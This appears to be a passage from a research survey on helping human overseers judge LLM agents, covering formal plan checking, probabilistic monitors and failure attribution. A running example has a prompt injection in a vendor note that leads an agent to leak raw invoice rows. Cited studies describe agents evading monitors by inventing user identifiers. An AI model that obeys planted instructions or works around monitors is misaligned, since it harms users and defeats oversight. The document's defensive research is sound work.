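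Each participant had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One bug, in a 2,403-line version of Tetris, made square blocks rise when the player rotated them. The other, in NanoXML, a 4,408-line program that reads structured text files, caused an error on valid input. The tool scored each line using records of which tests executed it and which tests failed. In the main experiment, 24 participants used the tool for one bug and an ordinary debugger for the other.

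| Average time (minutes:seconds) | With the ranked list | With an ordinary debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all participants | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| NanoXML, all participants | 20:16 | 22:30 |
| Tetris, participants who solved both bugs | 8:51 | 14:28 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. It concerns ten participants whom Parnin and Orso selected based on their results, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the original groups.

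A follow-up with ten new participants changed the faulty line's position in the ranked list. In Tetris, the average time rose from 10:12 to 12:36 when the line moved down from 7th to 35th place. In NanoXML, moving the line up from 83rd to 16th place should have helped, but the average time rose from 15:12 to 18:30. Neither difference was significant, and ten people are too few to show that rank doesn't matter. Still, rank might matter less than researchers assume, because the recorded clicks show that participants jumped around the list and reversed direction about ten times on average. Four of those given the lowered Tetris line instead visited a higher-ranked line in the same function.

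The result most relevant to oversight is that participants could see the faulty line without recognising the fault, or at least without understanding it well enough to stop looking. Of the ten whose clicks on that line Parnin and Orso could analyse, only one stopped using the tool at that point. The others continued for another ten minutes on average. Participants asked for the values variables had when each line ran, and for the reason a line was on the list.

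The ranked list did have one promising effect. Several participants without it got the Tetris block to behave correctly by changing the rotation code, but left the actual fault, a wrong number of orientations, in place. Nobody who used the list to fix the bug did this.

A tool that answers questions may help more than a list. Parnin and Orso describe an earlier study of Whyline, which lets a programmer click on something on the screen and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue. Whyline then shows the responsible code and takes further questions. In a study with 20 participants and two real bugs in a 150,000-line program, those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with only a traditional debugger. *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a later paper that Orso co-wrote, proposes an interactive tool that uses the programmer's feedback to locate the fault.

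### From repairing a system to approving an action

Engineers usually know the system they are examining or have time to learn it. An overseer may have only a minute to judge a task they have never seen, which leaves no time for ten more minutes of searching after reaching the right entry. Highlighting e5 in the auditor's log would put the overseer in the same position as a programmer looking at the faulty line. "Writes report.csv" looks harmless unless the display also shows that the file contains raw rows and that the user allowed only totals.

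Engineers and overseers also have different aims. An engineer has to find a repair, which the Bosch participants found difficult even with an explanation. An overseer can correctly refuse e8 without knowing how to repair the agent, so that decision may require less evidence. But an overseer who approves e8 cannot get the raw rows back, whereas an engineer whose repair is incomplete can run the checker again and get another counterexample.

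Poor evidence would probably frustrate overseers too. Several NanoXML participants abandoned the ranked list because it contained too many irrelevant lines, and an overseer who receives many false alarms has a similar reason to stop reading them.

The debugging tasks had no cases in which an overseer should approve the action. Participants knew that something was wrong and had to find it, so an explanation that made every alarm convincing could have scored well. On an approval screen, the same explanation would lead overseers to refuse harmless actions. An experiment on oversight therefore has to include false alarms so that it can also measure the legitimate approval rate.

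## What must be modelled before a checker can judge a language-model agent?

Before a model checker can produce a counterexample, someone has to formally describe the agent's plan, its environment and the rule to be checked. Engineers who debug a chip or a program already have something formal to check, but an agent usually comes with a request in plain language and a plan in prose, or with no written plan at all. The description of the plan specifies which actions the agent may take and in what order. The description of the environment covers what each action changes and the effects that documents, tools and other people may have.

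In the auditor case, the checker's model must specify that the agent writes report.csv before sending it, that the auditor can read whatever the file contains, that a vendor note may contain instructions the agent will follow, and that raw rows must never reach the auditor. If any of this is wrong, a counterexample may be valid in the model but not in the real system.

### From a plain-language request to a broken rule

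Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, built a system that lets people without training in formal methods check a language model's plans. In their running example, a family counsellor has to bring three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, escorting one at a time. Person 3 is in conflict with both of the others, so the counsellor must not leave person 3 alone with either. The system works as follows:

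1. The user types the request, and GPT-4 drafts a plan in prose.
2. GPT-4 also extracts the rules from the request and sorts them into template categories, such as the order of events or things that must not happen together.
3. It uses the templates to write each rule in linear temporal logic, then translates the formula for the model checker PRISM.
4. It turns each rule back into English. The user ticks the correct ones and can ask for new translations of the others.
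5. The user sets a slider for each rule. At 100%, any violation makes the plan invalid. Lower settings make the rule a preference.
6. GPT-4 translates the plan into PRISM's language, and the checker compares every state of the plan with the rules.
7. The user and the planner receive a list of the broken rules. The planner makes up to three attempts before the user has to change something.

This evidence is very short because it states the rule and omits the path. In the auditor case, the user would learn that the plan sends raw rows to the auditor, but not which step put them in the file.

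A list of broken rules can also lead the user to give up a rule unnecessarily. After several failed attempts, the user in the example relaxes the hospital's requirement to escort one person at a time, even though a plan exists that keeps every rule. The counsellor can take person 3 across, then person 2, bring person 3 back, take person 4 across, and return for person 3. The checker had shown only that the planner's attempts broke rules, not that every plan would. It could have found this solution if its model had included all possible moves instead of a single plan.

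The sliders create another uncertainty because the checker tests the plan against a sample of the rules, and rules with low settings are less likely to be in the sample. A plan can therefore pass because the checker never tested it against a rule with a low setting.

Twelve people tried the full system, a version without sliders, a version without the rule translator, and a plain language model. They rated the full system significantly higher than the plain model for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Without the translator, five participants gave up after one or two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they could not correct it. All the measures were ratings or interviews, so the study shows that people liked having their plans checked, but it does not show that they judged plans better.

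In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 participants accepted or rejected plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, and half of the language model's plans were wrong. Participants who saw only the plan judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly. An explanation of what was wrong raised this to 1.76. However, the explanation also stated whether the plan was correct, so participants could have scored 2 by believing it. The explanations were accurate by design, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice a false one.

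### Translating a plan into states

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models translate plans into a form that a model checker can test. They used problems from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, each with an English description and a plan that may or may not work. The language model turns each fact into a yes-or-no variable and each action into an update that takes effect only if the action's preconditions hold. A variable called `stage` keeps the actions in order. The model checker NuSMV then tests whether the goal eventually holds, which is written as the formula `F(goal)`.

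In such a model of the auditor case, `file_raw` would become true at stage 5 if the table is open, and `sent_raw` would become true at stage 8 if `file_raw` is true.

| Model and method | No usable verdict | Accuracy on the remaining plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translating and checking | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, judging the plan directly | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, translating and checking | 6.9% | 95.9% |
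| GPT-5, judging the plan directly | 0% | 99.6% |

Both models did better when they judged the plan directly. If missing verdicts count as failures, translation with GPT-5 judged about 89% of the plans correctly. Most of its wrong verdicts were false alarms. It rejected about 7% of the valid plans, and fewer than 1% of the plans it passed were invalid.

The missing verdicts came from models that NuSMV could not read. More worryingly, some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. The accuracy figures cannot show this, because a wrong model can still give the right verdict. Newer language models may translate better, but testing only their verdicts would still not show whether the translations are faithful.

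Unlike a direct judgment, translation produces a model that people can inspect. But the same language model writes both the state graph and the formula. If it misreads the request, the same mistake can appear in both, and the check will pass.

If an agent writes its plan as a program, there is no prose to translate. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that uses two language models. One writes the plan in a restricted form of Python and never reads untrusted documents. The other reads the documents but has no tools, and returns only values such as an email address. CaMeLoT uses fixed rules to convert the program into a state machine, and it labels each value with its origin. A value computed from several others gets the label of the least trustworthy one.

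Suppose a plan reads the messages in a channel, extracts Bob's address from them and writes to that address. The plan violates a rule that allows only trusted recipients, because the address comes from text an attacker could have written. The model checker finds this violation before the agent uses any tool. CaMeLoT then describes the violating path in plain language so the planner can repair the plan.

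In the auditor case, this design would prevent the vendor note from adding a step to the plan, since the model that writes the plan never sees the note. It would also make the agent somewhat less flexible, because the agent can't add a useful step that a document suggests.

### Learning a model from past runs

Many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the previous one, so there is no complete plan to translate. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that instead learns a Markov chain from the agent's past runs. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

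Experts first choose the facts that matter: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The program reduces every moment of the past runs to these facts and counts the transitions between the resulting states. In the example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, or about 17%. Some possible transitions may never have occurred in the recorded runs, so the program adds 1 to the count of each before calculating its probability:

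`P(i→j) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)`

Here `n_ij` is the number of observed transitions from state i to state j, `n_i` is the total number of transitions from i, and `k_i` is the number of states that could follow i.

During a new run, PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or warns it, naming the rule, the current state and the transition that creates the risk. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o mini:

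| Monitor's response | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

False alarms depend heavily on the threshold. In tests with a self-driving system that does not use a language model, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3. It flagged 75% of the safe cases at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7.

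The estimates also rest on little data, because the researchers learned each model from 30 runs. They calculate that household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to give 95% confidence that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. Even that many runs would not help if the experts chose the wrong facts, because the model assumes that the future depends only on the facts in the current state.

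Suppose that six of the auditor agent's 30 past runs contained a planted instruction, and that the agent wrote and sent raw rows in exactly those six. If the model includes only what the agent writes and sends, it estimates the chance of writing raw rows as (6+1)/(30+2), or 22%, and the chance of then sending them as (6+1)/(6+2), or 88%. The monitor would therefore estimate a 19% risk of a leak before every new report, even though the past runs suggest that the risk is near 100% with a planted instruction and near zero without one. The monitor becomes more useful at e5, when the agent writes the raw rows and the estimate rises to 88%. An overseer could then step in three events before the send.

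Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes updating the model while the agent works. The program learns a Markov decision process, and a human overseer can watch figures such as the probability of success and the expected number of cycles to completion on a dashboard and intervene. It is a proof of concept, applied to a bug-fixing agent, and developers have to define the states by hand. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help choose the states. In either case, an overseer shown a risk of 19% has nothing specific to verify unless the display also shows the likely unsafe paths.

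### A mistranslated plan

Evidence from any of these methods can be false, and an overseer can notice this only if the display shows more than the verdict.

Suppose the agent's plan says "write up the invoices and send the report", and the translator turns the first step into "write the totals". The checker finds no violation, and the overseer approves a plan the agent never proposed. To notice this, the overseer would need to see the agent's words next to a plain description of each formal step, with the translator's additions and omissions marked. Another test is to insert an obvious violation, such as sending the invoice table to the auditor, and see whether the checker catches it.

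These mistakes are easy to miss because the translation usually looks well formed. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1% had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

### A rule that doesn't say what the user meant

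One of VeriPlan's template examples says that there is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. Its formula is:

`G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty`

Under the usual reading of the symbols, this means that if it is always 6 p.m. on Wednesday, a dinner party happens at some point. No real schedule can break that rule. Adding brackets so that `G` covers the whole formula only partly solves the problem, because `F` would still allow the party to happen on Thursday.

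VeriPlan asks users to approve an English version of each rule, but the English could match the original request even when the formula does not. The overseer would also need to see examples that the formula accepts and rejects, especially near misses. An example with a party on Thursday would immediately expose this mistake. For `G ¬sent_raw`, a useful near miss would be a run that sends the auditor the vendors' bank details.

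In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) have a language model draft the rules for a domain such as airline bookings, then check them by hand against the written policy, clause by clause. This effort is worthwhile because they can reuse the checked rules for every task in that domain. A user's instruction such as "summary totals only" applies to only one task, so it is unlikely that anyone will check its translation into a rule as carefully.

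### An environment that allows the impossible

Checkers often use models that allow more than can really happen, to avoid missing violations. In CaMeLoT's models, for instance, a loop can end or continue after any round, regardless of what the program would do. Suppose a plan masks ten invoices in a loop and then sends them to an auditor. The model allows the loop to stop after three, so the checker might report that the auditor receives unmasked invoices. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can block safe plans.

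To recognise such a false alarm, the overseer would need to see which steps of the counterexample depend on assumptions about the environment. Someone could then replay those steps on a copy of the system. If the loop masks all ten invoices in every replay, the overseer has good reason to doubt the alarm.

A model that leaves out something possible is more dangerous, because the checker may return no counterexample. If the model of the auditor task assumes that vendor notes never contain instructions, the plan passes. The overseer would therefore need a list of the model's assumptions about documents, tools and people. Old logs can also help, because any recorded run that the model could not have produced proves that something is missing from the model.

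The facts in a model may also come from an unreliable detector. Suppose two detectors look for raw rows in a file, and each misses them 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss them only 0.25% of the time, but if they fail on the same files, both miss them 5% of the time. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper limits on the probability of a violation that hold however the errors are related. An overseer who sees a low risk figure should be able to tell whether it assumes that the detectors' errors are independent.

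### An agent that departs from its plan

A correct check of the plan does not cover an agent that departs from it. In the auditor case, the planned step might be to write the totals to report.csv, while the agent writes raw rows there instead. The tool and the file name are the same, so a list of tool calls would not reveal the difference. The overseer would need to see the planned step beside the contents of the actual call.

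Soteria checks the plan in advance with the program verifier Dafny, but the agent can still choose other actions. A monitor therefore tests every call against the rules and blocks violations, and the agent can use the verified plan to continue. Across 207 tasks and four language models, no run broke a formal rule, and task success averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternative methods. The perfect compliance follows largely from the design, since the monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues use to measure compliance. It does not show that the rules capture the whole policy.

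Blocking actions without offering a safe way to continue can work badly. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which monitors stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication. An overseer judging a pending action should see what the monitor has recently blocked, because the new action may be a way around a block.

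Agents may also act on outdated or mistaken beliefs about the environment. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave agents tasks in plain language and used a hidden formal model to decide whether each action was possible. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a complete plan in advance, but no setup solved more than 40% when acting step by step. Agents acting step by step could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out, so the paper attributes the difference to their behaviour rather than to a harder task. They changed the environment far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an impossible action. The models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. Overseers would still benefit from seeing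 when an agent last checked the facts its next action depends on.

### Plans with hundreds of actions

Dantas and colleagues found that none of the 38 studies in their survey applied model checking to realistic tasks that may involve hundreds of actions, such as fixing bugs in large software projects. Existing verified systems handled 5 to 30 actions. One reason is that the number of possible states doubles with every independent yes-or-no fact.

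CaMeLoT and Soteria both appeared after the survey's main search ended in May 2026. Both keep the problem small. CaMeLoT's model does not grow with the number of times a loop repeats. Soteria verifies reusable sub-plans separately, then treats each one as a single step with a stated result. The published results cover compliance and task success on tool-use benchmarks but do not establish that either method can handle hundreds of actions.

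Using sub-plans also changes what the overseer sees. If "prepare the report" is a single step, the evidence no longer shows how the raw rows got into the file, and the overseer has to open the sub-plan to find out. If the sub-plan's stated result is only that report.csv exists, the verifier cannot rule out raw rows in the file and will reject even a plan that sends totals.

Besides size, another obstacle is that the agent's workflow may not be known in advance. AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if the graph exists before the agent starts. A coding agent that chooses each edit after seeing the latest test results has no such graph. Its overseer can use a monitor to check each action as it comes, but an explanation of what went wrong usually has to start from the recorded run.

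## How is the decisive step found in a recorded agent run?

Failure attribution means finding the step that made an agent's run fail and, where several agents work together, the agent that took it. The usual target is the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This applies the but-for test to a whole step instead of a single fact. An investigator who knows the decisive step can start by reading a few entries of a long trace.

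The decisive step is hard to find because its consequences often look worse than the step itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, a web-browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover also go wrong. A method that scores each step separately may pick one of those attempts as the decisive step instead of the click.

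### Accuracy since the Who&When benchmark

Work on automatic attribution began with Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labeled with the decisive step and the responsible agent. 126 come from systems assembled by an algorithm, and the other 58, which are much longer, come from hand-built systems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 25.5% on the first group and 8.8% on the second.

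The highest figure reported for all 184 runs by late 2026 appears to be 52.7%, in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The step chosen by its method is within three steps of the labelled one in 71.7% of runs. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested another method on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of longer runs.

| Test set | Runs | Average steps | Exact step found | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
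| Who&When, all runs | 184 | 22.2 | 52.7% | DeFA |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | 8.7 | 54.8% | CoLFA |
| Who&When, hand-built | 58 | 51.6 | 29.3% | CoLFA |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156.0 | 23.6% | CoLFA |

Some other systems do better on the hand-built runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, got 39.3% by prompting Claude Opus 4.8 directly, though apparently on only 28 test runs.

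Small differences between papers mean little, because results depend on the set-up. A single prompt to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the decisive step in 3.4% of the hand-built runs when Luo and colleagues tested it, but in 12.1% when Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *CoEvo-RSI*. A stronger model does not necessarily do better. CoLFA found 46.2% of the decisive steps in Who&When with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.7% with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

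Accuracy is much higher when researchers insert the errors. On 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark with inserted errors, DeFA found 80.3% of the decisive steps. The same model found 69.7% with a single prompt, compared with 17.9% on the original Who&When. Inserted errors may be easier to spot, but their labels are also more certain, so this comparison does not show how much of the original benchmark's difficulty comes from its labels.

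### Tracing information backwards

One family of methods works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows these links back from the failure. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, describe one such method:

1. A language model describes how the run should have gone. It sees the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final output, but none of the steps in between, so the agent's own mistaken reasoning can't mislead it.
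2. The method summarises the run and picks out suspicious steps, such as those that depart from the expected course or ignore a tool's error message.
3. It labels the links between these steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, ignore it, correct it or introduce a new error, or the earlier step may lead nowhere.
4. It discards steps whose effects cannot reach the final output, and keeps at most three candidates.
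5. It judges whether correcting each candidate would have produced the expected output, then checks the steps next to its choice.

In the auditor case, suppose the expected result is that the auditor has the totals but no raw rows. The table lists all eight events, although the method would label links only between suspicious ones.

| Event | Link to the rest of the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| e8, sends report.csv | Uses the file from e5 | Passes on an earlier error |
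| e7, checks the file size | Nothing later uses the result | Discarded |
| e6, logs progress | Nothing later uses the entry | Discarded |
| e5, writes the raw rows | Uses the table from e1 and the instruction from e3 | Introduces the error |
| e4, computes totals | Supplies figures the auditor may see | Discarded |
| e3, reads the vendor note | Supplies the planted instruction | Influences e5, but reading the note was part of the task |
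| e2, looks up exchange rates | Supplies e4 | Discarded |
| e1, opens the invoice table | Supplies e4 and e5 | Part of the task |

The search therefore identifies e5 as the decisive step. The last check is whether writing totals at e5 would have led to the expected result. It probably would have, since e8 would then have sent a harmless file. But the agent would still have read the planted note and might have put the rows back before sending, and nobody can rule that out by reading the log.

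DeFA recovers some links from the conventions of the agent software, for instance by matching each tool request with its result. A language model adds links wherever a later step uses earlier content. The method then builds a second graph, which shows how errors spread from suspicious steps and whether later steps corrected them. Other researchers build similar graphs for human reviewers.

In one Who&When run, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, another agent uses it at step 16 to count the films that two top-ten lists share, and the answer given at step 19 is five, when the correct answer is six. The missing film is tenth in the retrieved table, but the second agent takes the eleventh film instead. The graph links steps 12, 16 and 19, and comparing the table with how the second agent used it shows that the mistake happened at step 16.

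How well these methods work depends on which links they find. CoLFA follows handoffs between agents and distinctive values that recur in the log, and it can choose only among the steps it reaches this way. In the auditor case, the file contains the invoice rows, so the link from e1 to e5 is easy to establish. The link from e3 to e5 is less certain, because the agent may follow the planted instruction without quoting it. If the method misses that link, the explanation leaves out the planted note, as happened with delta debugging.

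### Testing each step against generated rules

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for a run and test every step against them. Some rules apply throughout the run and come from the tools' specifications and any written policy the organisation has. Others come from the task and what has happened so far in the run.

Each rule has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. For rule C at step k:

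- If the guard is false, AgentRx skips the rule.
- If the guard is true, AgentRx records whether the step satisfies or violates the assertion, along with the evidence.

Code checks some assertions, such as whether two numbers are equal, and a language model checks those that depend on meaning. In one example, a shop's agent retrieves a product's details and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a rule that the number must match the retrieved details, recounts the options and finds that the agent's number is wrong.

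The violations go into a log, which another language model reads together with the run. This judge picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, though it may disregard an entry if the context shows that it doesn't matter. For the auditor case, the log might look like this:

| Step | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| e5 | If the agent writes a file for the auditor, the file contains only totals | report.csv contains rows from the invoice table |
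| e8 | If the agent sends a file to the auditor, the file contains only totals | The attached report.csv contains the same rows |

The judge would choose e5. An overseer could check this answer by looking up two entries in the trace, which is easier than checking a language model's general account of what went wrong. But the log is useful only if AgentRx turns "summary totals only" into suitable rules. Rules based only on the tools' specifications would flag nothing, because both calls are correctly formed.

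Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx located failing steps 75% better on average than earlier work. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When, AgentRx found the labelled step in 36% to 40% of runs. It may have been at a disadvantage there because its developers define the target step differently from Who&When.

### What a label measures

Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In one run, Who&When labels a failure that the agents got around by switching from a web browser to a file tool. Barke and colleagues instead chose a later step, where the agents made a mistake with a file path and could not recover.

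Others use different definitions again. To locate harmful actions, Naagarajan and Streif look for the earliest change after which the agent can no longer reach its goal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for an error's origin, the earliest step at which the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. These definitions give three different answers for the auditor case:

| What counts | Step in the auditor case |
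|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed | e5 |
| First failure from which the agent does not recover | e5 |
| Earliest change that puts the goal out of reach | e8, because the agent could still have replaced the file before sending it |
| Origin of the error | Arguably e3, where the agent takes in the planted instruction |

Labels therefore depend on the annotators' instructions. *SearchAuditor* (2026) tells its annotators to count a step as decisive even if the agent could have recovered later, because almost any failed run could have been rescued. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that Who&When defines the decisive step by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but that the people and models labelling the step only read the logs.

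Many runs also contain more than one mistake. Naagarajan and Streif report that annotators marked several errors in 81.1% of the 143 traces in another benchmark, TRAIL. A method that picks a real error other than the labeled one gets no credit.

A method can often match the labels for the decisive step without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif collected failures on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. In three groups of these runs, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up although it could still have completed the task. No step in such a run made the task impossible, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and among those, always naming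 the last step did little better than chance.

The 67–96% range applies only to those three groups, although later papers sometimes cite it as a result about existing benchmarks in general. On Who&When, the best rule based on position alone is right 16% of the time for the algorithm-generated runs and 12% for the hand-built ones. The best published methods that Naagarajan and Streif compare reach 52% and 28%, so they do get something from reading the runs. The researchers recommend reporting the difference, which they call lift:

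`lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule`

This gives 36 and 16 percentage points.

The shortcut of always naming the last step could easily reappear in safety work. If a monitor stops every run at the first violation, the violation is always the last step. The shortcut would then score 100% at finding the violating action, but the overseer would already know that action from the alarm.

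### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether a proposed correction works. The agents do back-office tasks for a simulated online retailer, such as refunding late deliveries or handling product recalls. A program checks the final state of the simulated company exactly, including the amount of each refund.

A second model, the diagnoser, reads the complete run and learns that it failed, but not why. It names one step t and one replacement action a′. The test then works as follows:

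1. Restore the simulated company to its state just before step t, by repeating all earlier actions and confirming that every result is identical to the original.
2. Carry out a′ instead of the agent's original action.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own to the end.
4. Do this five times and record how often the agent succeeds.
5. Repeat the procedure with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract its success rate.

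Canale and Soulis call the result causal repair:

`causal repair(t, a′) = (1/5) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/5) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)`, summing over the five continuations j in each case

Here `a_t` is the original action, and Y is 1 if the continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. The placebo is needed because an agent may do better on a second try regardless of what the diagnoser proposes. When the researchers restored runs at random steps and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

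The diagnoser cannot coach the agent, because the test discards free-text explanations in the replacement action and shortens other text. The diagnoser has to help by changing the company's state or making the agent look something up.

In one of the runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The checker found only one problem after its 44 steps, which was that the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The diagnosers proposed different repairs:

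| Replacement action | Successes after replacement | Successes after placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 100% − 20% = +80 points |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% − 0% = +60 points |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0% − 60% = −60 points |

Seven of the 13 models proposed an email that scored +80. Changing the refund did harm because the run's refunds were already correct, so the change introduced a new error. The placebo for this change succeeded three times, probably because the agent then got another chance to write the email at step 43. Without the placebo, the changed refund would have scored 0, as if it had made no difference.

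The table also shows that more than one repair can be valid. Looking up an order at step 34 and correcting the email at step 43 both helped, but a benchmark with a single label per run would mark at least one of them wrong.

The full test used 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis kept only systematic failures, meaning that the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and that repeating its original action at the first irreversible step led to success at most one time in five. Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3.

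These scores do not establish a reliable ranking. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At that setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

The last-step shortcut performed poorly on this test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step, but +28.1 when it had to choose the last one. Agreement with other models also predicted success poorly. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of the runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth in causal repair.

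### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent these failures during the run. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervisor model received the run so far and the pending action. It could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The supervisor had no information about how the run would end, and the researchers added 25 runs that were going to succeed.

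GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but scored lowest of the five supervisors tested live. On the same 62 failures, its causal repair fell from +45.2 points afterwards to +30.6 live, the only significant drop among the four models tested both ways. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, did significantly better live than GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 successful ones. Its difficulty was that it tended to intervene early and often only made the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. It made the agent read something in 81% of its interventions in failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. In the auditor case, this would be like making the agent reread the user's instructions at e2, before it had seen the vendor note.

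This result gives overseers a reason to test a supervisor model on live decisions before relying on it, even if its explanations of past failures are excellent. The result concerns only one model in one simulated company, so it does not show that explaining and preventing failures are unrelated skills.

### From failed tasks to unsafe plans

Most attribution research starts from a run that failed its task, but an unsafe run may succeed. Rafi and colleagues define failure as a wrong final output. If the auditor receives a complete report on time, a program that checks only whether the report arrived will count the run as a success, leaving no failure to attribute.

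Replay can still work if the test for success includes the safety rule. In the auditor case, Y should be 1 only if the auditor receives the totals and never receives the raw rows. If Y tested only the safety rule, a diagnoser could get a high score by having the agent delete the report.

Unsafe actions may be easier to trace to a decisive step than ordinary failures, because an action such as a leak has a point after which nobody can undo it. Many of the τ-bench failures had no decisive step that replay could confirm, because the agent had merely stopped. But the agents in ReplayRCA made honest mistakes. An agent deliberately pursuing a forbidden goal could return to it after a single correction, so a low causal repair score would not prove that the diagnosis was wrong.

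Restoring the earlier state is also harder outside a simulation. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that agents' actions can have side effects on external services and that current testing tools offer limited support for reproducing failures. To replay the auditor case, an investigator would need copies, as they were before e5, of the files, the mail system and anything else the agent relied on.

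A run continued from a restored state may differ from the original run, even when the state appears to be a perfect copy. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored saved states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, continuations from 9 of 24 restored states differed from the original run. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of 24 differed. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing the copies would not have revealed that they differed from the original.

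The saved states had omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined when tools failed. Once it was saved, all 24 matched the original. The final grades never changed, so checking only whether the task succeeded would also have missed the differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program to choose the actions, so their result doesn't show how much such differences affect a language-model agent. They recommend that anyone using replay to find what caused a failure first continue from the restored state without changes and report how closely the result matches the original run.

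A repair can also succeed without revealing the earliest cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund may repair the run, and both count as correct.

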